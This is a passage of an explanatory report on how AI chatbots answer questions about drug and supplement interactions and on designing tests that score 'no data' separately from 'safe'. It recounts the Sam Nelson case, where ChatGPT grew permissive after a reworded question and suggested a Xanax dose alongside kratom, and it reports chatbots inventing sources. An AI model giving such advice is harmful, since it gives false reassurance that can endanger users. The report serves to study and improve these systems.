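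Reviewers rated the answers from 1 to 5. For safety, 70 of the 87 answers scored 5 and nine scored 4. The other eight (9%) scored 3 or lower. The researchers count these as critical failures because ChatGPT did not mention situations in which a pregnant woman should avoid the medicine. One answer left out the risk that taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) in the third trimester might cause a blood vessel in the fetus to close too early. The researchers note that the model's training data ended in January 2022 and that it could not consult newer sources.

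A pregnant woman could not tell an answer with a missing warning from an answer about a medicine with no known risks. She might also trust it more because the previous few answers were good, a danger Cornelison and colleagues call the "illusion of reliability". The count of eight failures is uncertain, though, because the two groups of reviewers agreed only slightly better than chance on safety before they discussed their scores (kappa 0.25). The researchers suggest that the low agreement may reflect the difficulty of judging risk when evidence is limited.

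The study doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers mention when data are missing, because the researchers had removed the medicines for which UpToDate had none. Their scoring could even reward an answer for hiding the gap. A complete answer got a 4 for completeness, and one that also added information from the literature got a 5. As an example of useful extra information, Cornelison and colleagues cite the pregnancy risk category ChatGPT gave for lansoprazole, a drug for stomach acid. This was presumably one of the FDA's old letter categories, which could hide a lack of data.

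### An audit of five chatbots

In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published an audit by Tiller and colleagues of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. In February 2025, 14 months before publication, the researchers asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2026), they deliberately worded the questions to strain the models.

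Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic, according to epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026). The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where 22% and 26% of answers were problematic, which implies that about two-thirds of the answers on the other three topics were problematic. Supplements come up often in two of those topics, nutrition and athletic performance. The questions were designed to provoke problematic answers, so these rates don't show how often ordinary questions get them.

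The chatbots refused to answer only twice in 250 attempts, and epocrates describes the answers as consistently confident. That suggests false reassurance, but the low refusal rate doesn't prove it, because a chatbot could answer every question and still make clear which treatments nobody has tested.

The ratings also combine opposite mistakes. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* quotes the audit's criticism of "hedging language that provided false balance between scientific and non-scientific information". An answer could therefore count as problematic because it endorsed an unproven treatment, which may be over-closure, or because it cast doubt on a settled question, which is under-closure. A developer who knew only that half the answers were problematic couldn't tell whether the chatbots needed to express more doubt or less.

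Open-ended questions produced far more highly problematic answers than closed ones, according to eWeek. When the audit's researchers asked for sources, the chatbots often gave incomplete or invented ones, with a median completeness of 40%, and none produced a fully accurate list. Both findings are reasons to be careful with the suggestion that users ask which study tested two substances together. Users who do ask should also check that the study exists.

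A chatbot that does search may still miss the relevant study. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) explains that chatbots typically draw their scientific content from publicly available articles, which make up only 30% to 50% of published studies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one study of a herb and a medicine exists, and a chatbot has access to 40% of studies. If it finds nothing, the chance that the study exists falls only to about 38%. Summaries of many paywalled papers are free to read, so a chatbot that searches them may do better.

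### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student from California, died in May 2025 after taking alcohol, kratom and the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. He had been asking ChatGPT about drugs for 18 months. His mother gave the chat logs to SFGATE, and its article *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) quotes them at length. The article is the most detailed public account of what a chatbot told one person about combining substances.

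Nelson's first question about drugs, in November 2023, was how much kratom to take. He said there wasn't much information online and he didn't want to take too much by accident. ChatGPT replied that it could not provide information or guidance on using substances and suggested he see a health professional. Nelson answered that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the page. He was right that kratom is understudied, but ChatGPT neither confirmed this nor explained which risks are known.

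ChatGPT's later answers were much more permissive. In February 2025, he asked whether it was safe to combine a high dose of Xanax with cannabis. ChatGPT said it wasn't, but after he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him specific advice on how to combine them.

On May 17, one of Nelson's friends used his account to report that he had taken a huge number of Xanax tablets. ChatGPT correctly treated this as an emergency and urged them to get help. But over the next ten hours, it also told Nelson that Xanax could relieve nausea caused by kratom. He then appears to have combined the two, since he asked whether the mixture could blur his vision. He said he didn't want to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs might be slowing his nervous system, but told him the blurred vision was "probably just a temporary side effect".

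He recovered that time. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers, and that Nelson's worry was justified.

Shortly after midnight on May 31, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a little Xanax would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he hadn't taken other depressants such as alcohol. It then described how Xanax could help and suggested an amount to take if his symptoms felt intense. It also gave advice in case the nausea continued, including advice on adding Benadryl, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness. His mother found him dead that afternoon. The toxicology report attributed his death to the combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which probably slowed his nervous system until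 he stopped breathing.

Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in a California court on May 12, 2026. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports that, according to the suit, ChatGPT advised him it was safe to take kratom with Xanax. A press release from the parents' lawyers, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, makes further claims, some of which go beyond the messages that SFGATE published.

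| What the parents or their lawyers allege | What SFGATE's account of the logs shows |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT advised that the combination was safe. | On the last night, ChatGPT called it dangerous, then explained how to do it. |
| It gave no basic warning that the mixture could be fatal. | It warned of danger, but the quoted messages from that night don't mention death. |
| It recommended a dose without being asked. | Nelson asked whether Xanax would help. The quoted question doesn't ask for a dose. |
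| It did not recommend medical attention as he was dying. | The quoted reply offers more advice from ChatGPT if the nausea lasts. Two weeks earlier, it had urged him to get emergency help. |

Gizmodo reports that, according to the complaint itself, ChatGPT warned Nelson that mixing drugs like Xanax with other sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. The word "safe" may therefore refer to an earlier conversation, or it may be the parents' interpretation of an answer that warned him and then told him how much to take.

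OpenAI called the death "a heartbreaking situation". It told CBS News that the version Nelson used is no longer available, that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, and that its current safeguards are designed to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and direct people to real-world help. It also told Scripps News that ChatGPT had initially refused to answer. But that refusal came in November 2023, before the 2024 release of GPT-4o, the version at the center of the lawsuit, so it is little evidence of how well GPT-4o's safeguards worked.

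Kratom and Xanax both slow the nervous system, so a pharmacologist could predict the danger without a study of the pair, unlike with an untested herb that nobody has reason to worry about. ChatGPT's warning shows that it had the relevant information. But it followed the warning with advice on how much to take, which may lead a reader to conclude that the danger applies only to larger amounts. No one had established a safe amount for a person in Nelson's condition. Smolin said that he would never recommend any dose of a depressant like Xanax to someone using kratom.

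If the logs are authentic, a widely used chatbot gave advice of this kind, and its answers could become more permissive when a user reworded a question or asked not to hear about risks. One case can't show how often this happens. Reporters learned of Nelson's conversations because he died and his mother looked through his computer, and nobody has published a count of similar conversations that ended in a refusal, a good warning or an unreported injury.

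It is also unclear from the case whether ChatGPT's last answer caused Nelson's death. He had drunk alcohol, which ChatGPT had told him in that answer not to combine with Xanax, and SFGATE reports that he may have taken 7-OH, a much stronger drug related to kratom. He had also used Xanax before and might have taken it that night anyway. But Smolin faulted chatbots for not asking the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. Before discussing Xanax, a pharmacist would have wanted to know whether Nelson had been drinking.

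## How can a test score "no data" and "safe" as different answers?

A test can detect false reassurance only if "no data" is one of the answers it accepts. Many tests don't accept it. Some researchers treat every pair missing from a database as non-interacting, and others remove the unclear questions before testing.

### When a missing pair counts as "no interaction"

In *Generative AI Platforms in Predicting Drug Interactions*, Apriansah, Kristin and colleagues asked three chatbots about 212 drug pairs, each combining warfarin or the heart drug digoxin with another medicine. For each pair, the chatbot had to choose "no known interaction", "minor", "moderate" or "major". They compared its choice with the rating in UpToDate Lexidrug (formerly Lexicomp), counting "moderate" and "major" as positive, and "minor" and "no known interaction" as negative.

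The negative group could therefore include minor interactions, pairs that someone had tested and cleared, and pairs that nobody had tested. There was no answer option for a chatbot that had no information about a pair. The closest option was "no known interaction", which counted as correct if Lexidrug had no information about the pair either.

Gemini agreed with Lexidrug on 72% of the pairs, ChatGPT-4o mini on 71% and Copilot on 66%. These results are weak. Lexidrug rated 135 of the 212 pairs moderate or major, so a program that always answered "moderate" would have scored 64%.

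Merging the categories probably had little effect on this study's results, because doctors have prescribed warfarin and digoxin for decades and few of the pairs can be wholly unstudied. The same scoring would be much more misleading for an obscure herb. A chatbot that answered "no known interaction" for every medicine paired with the herb might agree with Lexidrug almost every time.

Researchers who build models to predict interactions have this problem on a larger scale. Their databases list pairs that interact, but a model also needs examples of pairs that don't. Researchers usually draw these at random from the pairs the databases leave out.

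*ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its test pairs from DrugBank, a large drug database. The researchers selected 1,900 approved drugs, which can form about 1.8 million pairs. DrugBank lists an interaction for 565,731 of these pairs (31%). For each listed pair in a test, the researchers drew one unlisted pair and labeled it negative, though they acknowledge that the unlisted pairs are "unlabeled rather than verified non-interactions".

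To estimate how many of the labels are wrong, Liang and colleagues compared older and newer datasets built from DrugBank. Between 0.5% and 4% of the pairs missing from an older dataset appeared as interactions in a newer one. They consider these rates modest, but the rates are a minimum because they count only interactions recorded by the later date. The highest rate came from two consecutive versions of DrugBank, so it may reflect differences in how the datasets were compiled as much as new research.

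A few wrong labels may not change which of two models scores higher. The larger risk is in training, because labeling hundreds of thousands of unlisted pairs "no interaction" teaches a model to treat unlisted pairs as safe.

### When the unclear questions are left out

HRIPBench tests harm-reduction advice, which aims to make drug use less dangerous for people who aren't going to stop. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *HRIPBench*, built it from four public sources, including the UK government's Talk to Frank service and TripSit, a community project. It has 2,160 questions of three types:

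- 1,638 yes-or-no questions about safety limits, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking methoxetamine, a drug similar to ketamine
- 372 questions that ask for a number, such as how quickly nicotine reaches the brain when smoked
- 150 questions about whether it is safe to mix two substances.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the first two types of question from passages in the sources and was told to skip ambiguous information. A script produced the mixing questions from TripSit's risk chart. The models had to answer these with one of six labels, which ranged from "dangerous" to three kinds of "low risk" and included none that meant "unknown".

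Without help, the best of the 11 models, o4-mini, scored 88.8% on the safety limits. When the researchers supplied relevant passages from the sources, the top score rose to 95.3%, for DeepSeek-R1-70B. OpenBio-70B, a medical model, answered "no" to most of the questions and still got 59% right. On the numerical questions, accuracy was often below 60%, even when the researchers accepted answers that were off by half.

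Models usually overestimated the risk of mixing drugs, but some of their underestimates were serious. TripSit rates opioids with ketamine as dangerous because a person who passes out may choke on vomit. o4-mini rated the combination low risk "under careful medical supervision", which people using drugs at home don't have. Giving the models passages eliminated underestimates of two or more levels but made smaller underestimates more common.

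Skipping ambiguous passages is a sensible way to get questions with clear answers, and it gave GPT-4o-mini less opportunity to invent answers. But many illicit drugs have few human studies, so the skipped passages probably included many of the cases where a model is most likely to give false reassurance. The 95% score applies only to questions that the sources answer clearly. The studies of ChatGPT on kidney disease and pregnancy had the same limitation because they removed products with too little information.

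HRIPBench also measures how often a model gives a valid response, and treats a low rate as a sign of a less useful model. This is reasonable when a model refuses to discuss drugs at all, but a model that replied "nobody has studied this" to a yes-or-no question would also break the required format. Wang and colleagues could have kept the ambiguous passages and made "unclear" the right answer to questions about them.

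### A constructed example with three labels

In this example with invented numbers, a test contains 200 combinations. Of these, 80 have a documented interaction, good studies showed that 60 do not interact, and 60 have no data. Four models take the test, and each treats all the combinations in a group alike.

| Model | 80 documented interactions | 60 shown not to interact | 60 with no data | Score with two labels | Score with three labels |
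|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | "interacts" | "safe" | "safe" | 100% | 70% |
| Alarming | "interacts" | "safe" | "interacts" | 70% | 70% |
| Doubting | "unknown" | "unknown" | "unknown" | 0% | 30% |
| Correct | "interacts" | "safe" | "unknown" | 70% | 100% |

*Constructed example. With two labels, pairs with no data count as safe and "unknown" earns nothing.*

With two labels, the reassuring model gets a perfect score and the correct model loses 30 points for answering that there are no data, so a developer who relied on this score would choose the wrong model.

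Adding a third label corrects the ranking, but overall accuracy still hides the type of mistake. The reassuring and alarming models both score 70%, although one tells people that 60 untested combinations are safe and the other warns them against all 60. A separate measure distinguishes them:

False reassurance rate = P(model answers "safe" | the right answer is "no data")

The false reassurance rate is 100% (60/60) for the reassuring model and zero for the other three. But a low rate alone doesn't make a model's answers good. Although the doubting model never gives false reassurance, it gives no warning about any of the 80 documented interactions and leaves the question open for all 60 pairs shown not to interact, an under-closure rate of 100%.

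Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If 180 of the 200 combinations had no data, which may be closer to reality for obscure herbs, the doubting model would score 90% without using any information about them. Researchers therefore need to report results for each of the three groups separately.

### Matched questions and expert rubrics

A model might learn to answer "safe" for familiar drug names and "unknown" for unfamiliar plant names. Matched questions, like the pairs in CROWN-QA, guard against this by keeping the substances the same and changing only the evidence.

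For example, one version of a question could describe a study in which volunteers took a herb with a medicine and the medicine's blood level stayed within the no-effect range. A second version could describe the same study, except that the volunteers took the herb alone. The right answer to the first is that the herb doesn't meaningfully change the medicine's level, and to the second that there are no data on the combination. A model gets the point only if it answers both correctly. If the 60 safe pairs and 60 untested pairs in the constructed example were matched this way, the reassuring and doubting models would both score zero on them.

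Fixed labels are less useful for scoring the paragraphs that people get from chatbots. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics instead. Physicians wrote criteria for judging responses to its 5,000 health conversations, and each criterion adds or deducts points. An AI model checks which criteria a response meets.

One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. The conversations in this theme fall into three groups: those where more information from the user would reduce the uncertainty, those where it wouldn't, and those with no real uncertainty. A question about an untested herb belongs mainly in the second group. The third group can show whether a model hedges unnecessarily.

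A point total can still hide a dangerous statement. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for explaining how a herb acts and 3 for suggesting that the user ask a pharmacist, and deducts 6 for calling an untested combination safe. A response that does all three scores 2 points, while one that declines to answer scores 0. The test therefore needs to count false reassurances separately from the total.

Rubrics also reflect the people who write them. Wang and colleagues argue that HealthBench and similar tests are written from a clinical or academic perspective and may not suit people who use drugs, some of whom can't easily see a doctor. A physician who knows of no study may also assume that none exists, so someone has to search the literature before writing criteria about missing evidence.

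### Answer keys that record who looked

"No data" is a claim about the research available on a particular date. As far as Babos and colleagues could find, it was the right answer for kratom with dextromethorphan in 2020, but Tanna and colleagues' 2023 study changed that. A test that still used the 2020 answer key would mark a model wrong for an answer based on the newer study.

The choice of reference database also affects the score, because databases often disagree. Apriansah and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT-3.5 caught 91% of the interactions listed in Micromedex but 82% of those in Drugs.com.

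For each pair marked "no data", a useful key would record:

- the exact product and the question asked, such as whether a certain extract changes a medicine's blood level
- who searched, which sources they used and on what date
- whether they found no study, or found one that was too small or measured something else.

A pair marked "safe" needs a different record: the study, and the size of harm it would probably have detected.

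DrugAudit, a test with 3,772 questions from eight drug databases, does part of this. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HRIPBench, stored the answers with the database, the relevant text, its location and a link. For some questions, the right answer is "no data". There, a system gets credit for declining to answer and loses credit if it cites a source.

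The team's own system, DrugClaw, declined to answer 41% to 48% of the questions, depending on its settings. The researchers report that 91% to 97% of these refusals were correct, compared with 1% to 5% for the other systems. These figures are hard to reconcile. ToolUniverse, one of the other systems, declined 88% of all questions, so it must have declined most of those with no data. If at most 5% of its refusals were correct, the test can contain only about 620 questions with no data, but DrugClaw declined more than 1,500 questions, reportedly at least 91% of them correctly.

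This is probably because the percentages leave out many refusals. The AI model that graded the answers gave no usable verdict on 30% to 47% of DrugClaw's answers, and the researchers excluded those. DrugAudit shows that a test can reward "no data", but it doesn't show that DrugClaw's refusals are as reliable as reported.

Its "no data" answers come from individual database records, so they describe gaps in a database, not in research as a whole.

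### What each mistake costs

HRIPBench records whether a model rated a mixture as safer or more dangerous than it is, and separately counts ratings that are too safe by two or more levels. This is a good start, but the benchmark doesn't specify how many needless warnings are as bad as one false reassurance.

In the constructed example, suppose the penalty is 3 points for calling an untested pair safe and 1 for warning of an undocumented interaction. The penalty for saying "unknown" is 5 points for a documented interaction and 1 for a pair shown not to interact. The reassuring model then loses 180 points, the alarming model 60 and the doubting model 460. The reassuring and alarming models had the same accuracy, but the reassuring model loses three times as many points.

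The test must penalize a model for calling an untested combination safe, even if it later turns out to be harmless. Otherwise a model could score well by calling every untested combination safe, since most of them probably are harmless.

Needless warnings have a downside too, because people learn to ignore them. According to a review of 16 studies cited in *MARD* (Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues, 2026), prescribers override 90% of the interaction alerts from their software.

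No single set of penalties suits every question. Weak evidence can justify a warning against a herbal tea, because giving up the tea is a small loss. A warning that leads someone to give up an HIV drug does much more harm. Researchers should therefore publish the penalties they use and show whether other reasonable choices would change the ranking of models.

### Testing models on drugs without interaction records

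If a model has seen hundreds of warfarin's interactions, it can often guess correctly that warfarin interacts with another drug. That strategy fails for a new drug. Liang and colleagues designed ColdDDI to detect this strategy by hiding all the interaction records for one or both drugs in a pair during training.

Performance was measured with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen listed interaction above a randomly chosen unlisted pair. Guessing gives 0.5. DeepDDI, an older prediction model, scored 0.997 when it had seen both drugs in training but 0.672 when it had seen neither. All nine methods in the main comparison dropped by between 0.15 and 0.44. High scores on drugs seen in training are therefore poor evidence of how a model will do on a drug with no record.

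Apart from one method with unstable results, the best method for unseen drugs was Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned and given DrugBank facts about each drug. Its success depended on whether DrugBank showed a direct link between the two drugs, such as an enzyme that one blocks and the other needs.

| Type of interaction | Found when DrugBank shows a link | Found when it doesn't |
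|---|---|---|
| Changes a drug's level in the body | 89% | 40% |
| Changes a drug's effect | 93% | 62% |

*Share of listed interactions that the fine-tuned model found when it had seen neither drug, from Liang and colleagues.*

About two-thirds of the interactions in ColdDDI have no such link. For example, aspirin stops platelets from clumping, while warfarin reduces the supply of clotting factors, so they increase the risk of bleeding through separate routes. When DrugBank showed no link, the model often answered "no interaction", which treats a gap in the database as evidence of safety.

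The researchers also hid parts of the input to find out what the answers depended on. For interactions that change a drug's level, hiding the shared enzyme or transporter lowered the model's AUC by 8 points, while hiding the drugs' names did not lower it. Where there was no such link to hide, removing the names lowered the AUC by about 4 points. Some other methods received the same database, but their output barely changed when the link changed. A test of chatbots could likewise remove the key study from the documents and check whether the answer changes from "safe" to "unknown".

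ColdDDI has no "unknown" answer, so it can't reward a model for answering "unknown". Its drugs are also approved and well documented, and the researchers only hid their records, so the answers can be checked. An unstudied herb would probably lack the enzyme data that made some of the test cases easier.

MARD does allow a model to abstain. Riyazat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to classify the interaction between two drugs as one of seven kinds and to explain its reasoning from supplied facts. In one case, the drugs were mephedrone, an illegal stimulant, and mosapramine, an antipsychotic. All 11 categories of evidence were empty, and the prompt included an instruction to strongly consider abstaining. The model wrote that there was insufficient evidence to determine any effect, but it gave "adverse risk" as its final answer and marked that it was not abstaining.

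This was an unsupported warning, but a model that notices a gap and then ignores it could also give false reassurance. In a check of 5,000 pairs, a version of the model gave 138 answers that were flagged for noting a gap in the evidence without abstaining. Of those, 87% were wrong, compared with about 49% of answers across all the pairs. The doubts in the model's reasoning were therefore informative, and a score based only on the final label would miss them.

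The model also abstained too rarely when evidence was taken away. It normally received up to five similar drug pairs with known interactions. Without them, its average F1 score across the seven kinds of interaction fell from 0.53 to 0.18, but it abstained on only 19% of pairs, up from 5%.

The test offered the model little reward for abstaining more often. Every pair in the dataset has a listed interaction, so abstaining is never scored as correct, even for mephedrone and mosapramine when no evidence is supplied. Riyazat and colleagues describe the model's failure to abstain in that case as an error, but their main accuracy score would have given it no credit for abstaining. To give that credit, the test would need an answer key based on the evidence the model received, with "insufficient evidence" as the correct answer when it received none.

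## What do people conclude from "no known interactions"?

A user who takes "no known interactions" to mean "safe" is assuming that somebody has looked for interactions. Many people assume this about supplements before they ask a chatbot.

### What people already believe about supplements

In July 2026, 78% of US adults were taking at least one supplement and 19% were taking a herbal one, according to Pew Research Center's *About 8 in 10 Americans take supplements*. In Consumer Reports' *Supplements* (2022), a survey of 3,070 US adults, 61% of those who had ever taken a supplement had taken one alongside a prescription medicine in the past year.

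The survey also asked whether various statements about supplements were true.

| Statement | True | False | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA has tested supplements for safety | 34% | 42% | 24% |
| The government requires manufacturers to warn about dangers and side effects | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| "Natural" ensures that a supplement is wholesome or safe | 31% | 48% | 21% |
| Supplements are safer than prescription and over-the-counter drugs | 29% | 37% | 34% |

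*Answers from Consumer Reports, with "mostly true" and "mostly false" included.*

The belief about warnings probably matters most. US law requires warnings on a few products, such as iron pills, but has no general rule that companies must warn about every danger. Nearly half of adults think it does. If they were right, a label without warnings would be good evidence of safety, so they have a sensible reason to find a missing warning reassuring.

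Supplement users may be even more trusting. In a June 2021 online survey, 52% of them thought the FDA had declared most supplements safe and effective, and 32% thought a dangerous supplement would not be allowed on sale, according to Sleep Review, a trade magazine. The 52% isn't directly comparable with Consumer Reports' 34%, because the questions differed and the 52% covers only supplement users.

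Where a product is sold can also suggest that someone has checked its safety. Wierzejska, Wiosetek-Reske and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements*, gave 397 adults in central Poland the text of four radio advertisements. Of these, 42% thought that the sale of supplements in pharmacies shows that their safety is adequately controlled, and half thought that "contains natural ingredients" meant a product was safer than a synthetic one. The participants were mostly pupils, students and members of clubs for older people, so the percentages don't describe Poland as a whole.

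Small percentages in such surveys call for some caution. Consumer Reports included an invented seal of approval, "Test Labs USA", in a list of things people might look for when shopping, and 14% of those who had ever taken supplements chose it. Some may have answered carelessly, while others may trust anything that sounds official.

### What 44 studies found about interactions

Dores, Peixoto and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge and Beliefs about Herb/Supplement Consumption and Herb/Supplement–Drug Interactions*, reviewed 44 studies with 16,929 participants. They concluded that most people take supplements and prescription drugs together, but that only a small percentage know how the two can interact.

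The review doesn't give that percentage. The studies asked different questions in many countries, and Dores and colleagues described the results without combining them into one estimate. The participants also included professionals as well as ordinary users. Thirteen studies included pharmacists, 11 included other healthcare workers, 12 included the general public, and nine included patients.

Beliefs varied a lot between these groups. Patients in some studies considered herbs completely safe, while pharmacists were generally more aware of the risks. But one of the review's examples of pharmacists' knowledge is that St John's wort can raise the level of digoxin, a heart medicine, when the herb actually lowers it. The reviewers may have made this mistake rather than the pharmacists, since the review also wrongly calls digoxin a "highly carcinogenic organophosphate".

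Dores and colleagues also report that people who stopped a prescribed drug mainly did so because it didn't seem to work, not because of an interaction. Those two reasons are hard to tell apart, because an interaction that weakens a medicine makes it look like the medicine doesn't work. The patient may then stop the medicine and keep taking the herb.

### What the US disclaimer changes

Many American supplements already carry a disclaimer. If a company claims that its product supports a function of the body, the label must say "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease.

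The disclaimer has little effect, according to a review of 11 studies in *Health Affairs*, summarized in Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*. Consumers either didn't notice the disclaimer or said it hadn't changed their view, and randomized tests found little difference between products with and without it. Many people still believed the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it hadn't. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 49% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly thought that herbal and weight-loss products needed government approval for effectiveness before sale.

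MM+M, a trade magazine on medical marketing, reports from the same review that news of FDA approval did make consumers see a product as safer. People may therefore pay attention when told that someone has checked a product but overlook a notice that nobody has.

People may still be able to understand missing evidence. The disclaimer is in small print and concerns a claimed benefit, not the product's safety, so someone could read it carefully and reasonably continue to think the product was harmless. It also doesn't explain that companies can sell supplements without the FDA's approval. In one experiment, people who learned how the 1994 law works rated supplements as less safe and less effective than other participants did.

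Conveying the strength of evidence is even harder. FDA tested several ways of showing people how well science supports a health claim, with the evidence graded from A (strongest) to D (weakest). The wordings had some success in marking the weaker claims, but none reliably showed people the difference between A and B, and none significantly changed how safe people thought the product was.

### How people fill in a short phrase

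People often infer more from a label than it states. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (2025), Assadourian, Peterson and Navar randomly assigned 4,403 US adults to see different labels and asked which diseases the product was likely to prevent or treat.

About half the participants saw a label for "Viadin H", a made-up supplement. Of those whose label mentioned heart health or heart function, about 40% thought the supplement was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with about 22% of those whose label mentioned the brain. Nobody could have already known about Viadin H, so the difference came from the label's wording. Some participants also expected it to prevent cancer or weak bones, which no label mentioned, so part of the 40% probably reflects guessing.

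The other participants saw a fish oil label. When the label had no health claim, 54% thought the oil was likely to reduce heart attack risk. This rose to 63% with the claim "Supports heart health". It rose to 60% with an FDA-approved claim that fish oil "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease", even though the research was described in small print on the back as "supportive, but not conclusive".

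Wording had the most influence on people who didn't take fish oil. Among them, "supports heart health" raised the figure from 43% to 56%, while regular users' answers did not differ significantly between labels. These results concern benefits, but if the same pattern holds for interactions, a chatbot's wording will matter most for a herb that the user knows little about.

### Why silence from an expert reassures

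If a pharmacist discusses a herb with you and doesn't mention a danger, you have reason to feel safer, because a pharmacist who knew of one would probably have brought it up. You learn nothing from the same omission by a friend who knows nothing about medicines.

Harris and colleagues' formula for a missing entry also applies to a speaker's silence. They tested a similar inference with 95 students at Cardiff University. The students read a fictional applicant James's application to study mathematics at university and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. They then read a reference for him and rated him again.

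One group read a reference from the teacher who had taught James mathematics for his final school exams. It said only that he was punctual and always tried to look smart. Their ratings of him fell by about half a standard deviation of the individual changes. A second group read the same words from a tutor who met James once a term, and their ratings showed no reliable change. In a third group, the teacher first praised James's mathematical ability at length. The remark about punctuality then raised his ratings, because it no longer suggested that the teacher was avoiding mention of his ability.

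The students' explanations support this account. One wrote, "He left out lots of information about his ability."

The evidence that the writer's expertise made the difference is weaker. The gap between the teacher's and the tutor's effects was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, *p* would be about 0.07. The researchers also asked students how likely the writer would be to mention James's mathematical ability if he were good at mathematics, and if he weren't. By Bayes' theorem, the answers of 58 of 62 students implied that the omission should lower their estimate of his ability. Those 58 must include most of the tutor's group, yet that group's ratings hardly changed.

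The same reasoning leads to a favorable conclusion about a medicine, because the missing information would have been bad news. In *Why patients fail to seek information on OTC product interactions*, Magee, Schwartz and colleagues (2025) interviewed 60 people who took the blood thinner apixaban, 55 of whom also used supplements or non-prescription medicines. Many expected their doctors to warn them of any problem. One said that if the doctor doesn't mention anything, "it's most likely that there wouldn't be serious side effects".

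That is a good inference if the doctor knows what the patient is taking. But in the team's earlier survey of 771 apixaban patients, a third hadn't told their healthcare providers about the non-prescription products they used.

### How far this carries over to a chatbot

The students knew how well the teacher and the tutor knew James, but a chatbot's user usually has to guess how much information the chatbot has about a particular herb. A fluent answer about the plant's history, uses and dose may make the chatbot seem like an expert.

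Suppose that one herb in ten interacts with a certain medicine, and that a pharmacist mentions 90% of the real interactions and never warns of one that doesn't exist. If the pharmacist mentions none, the chance of an interaction falls from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose that a chatbot knows and mentions only 20% of the interactions of obscure herbs. If it mentions none for such an herb, the chance is still about 8%. A user who assumes the chatbot knows as much as the pharmacist will underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven.

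"No known interactions" could reassure a user more than silence would, because it answers the question directly and sounds like the result of a search. The faint-praise experiment didn't test explicit statements like this or non-human sources, so it supports the general reasoning but doesn't show how strongly a chatbot's answer would affect people.

Magee and colleagues checked each product in their study in two references, Lexicomp and Natural Medicines. For turmeric, melatonin and two other supplements, Lexicomp listed "no known interactions" with apixaban, while Natural Medicines advised caution because of a moderate interaction. Natural Medicines may have based its warnings on thin evidence, but a patient who took Lexicomp's phrase to mean "safe" would not know about them.

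### How people judge a chatbot's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its prose. Each of 301 people in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now out of date.

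People who read the models' usual explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. They were also only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, participants were more confident in the correct answer about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore held useful information about the answers' reliability that didn't reach readers.

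The researchers then had the models begin their answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For all three models, people's confidence fell as the model expressed less certainty. This is more encouraging than the results for supplement disclaimers, perhaps because the models expressed doubt at the start of the answer and only about that answer.

Across the three models, longer explanations also made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while answers with no explanation had about nine. Participants ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. A few paragraphs about a herb's traditional uses might make "no known interactions" more convincing, even if none of the added text is about interactions.

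In a simulation that kept only the ratings where the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth. But the match didn't help participants choose better answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. They knew when to doubt the model's answer but didn't have a better one. Someone asking about a herb has other options, such as calling a pharmacist or not taking it.

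### Whose uncertainty is it?

Every question in that experiment had a known answer, so "I am not sure" could only mean that the model might be wrong. With an untested herb, the model may be certain that nobody knows whether it interacts with a drug.

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared wordings that come close to this distinction. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

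The weaker result for the impersonal version is a concern because that version is closer to what a chatbot would need for an untested herb. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because a significant effect for one wording and not the other doesn't establish that the two differ, and the questions participants answered had correct answers.

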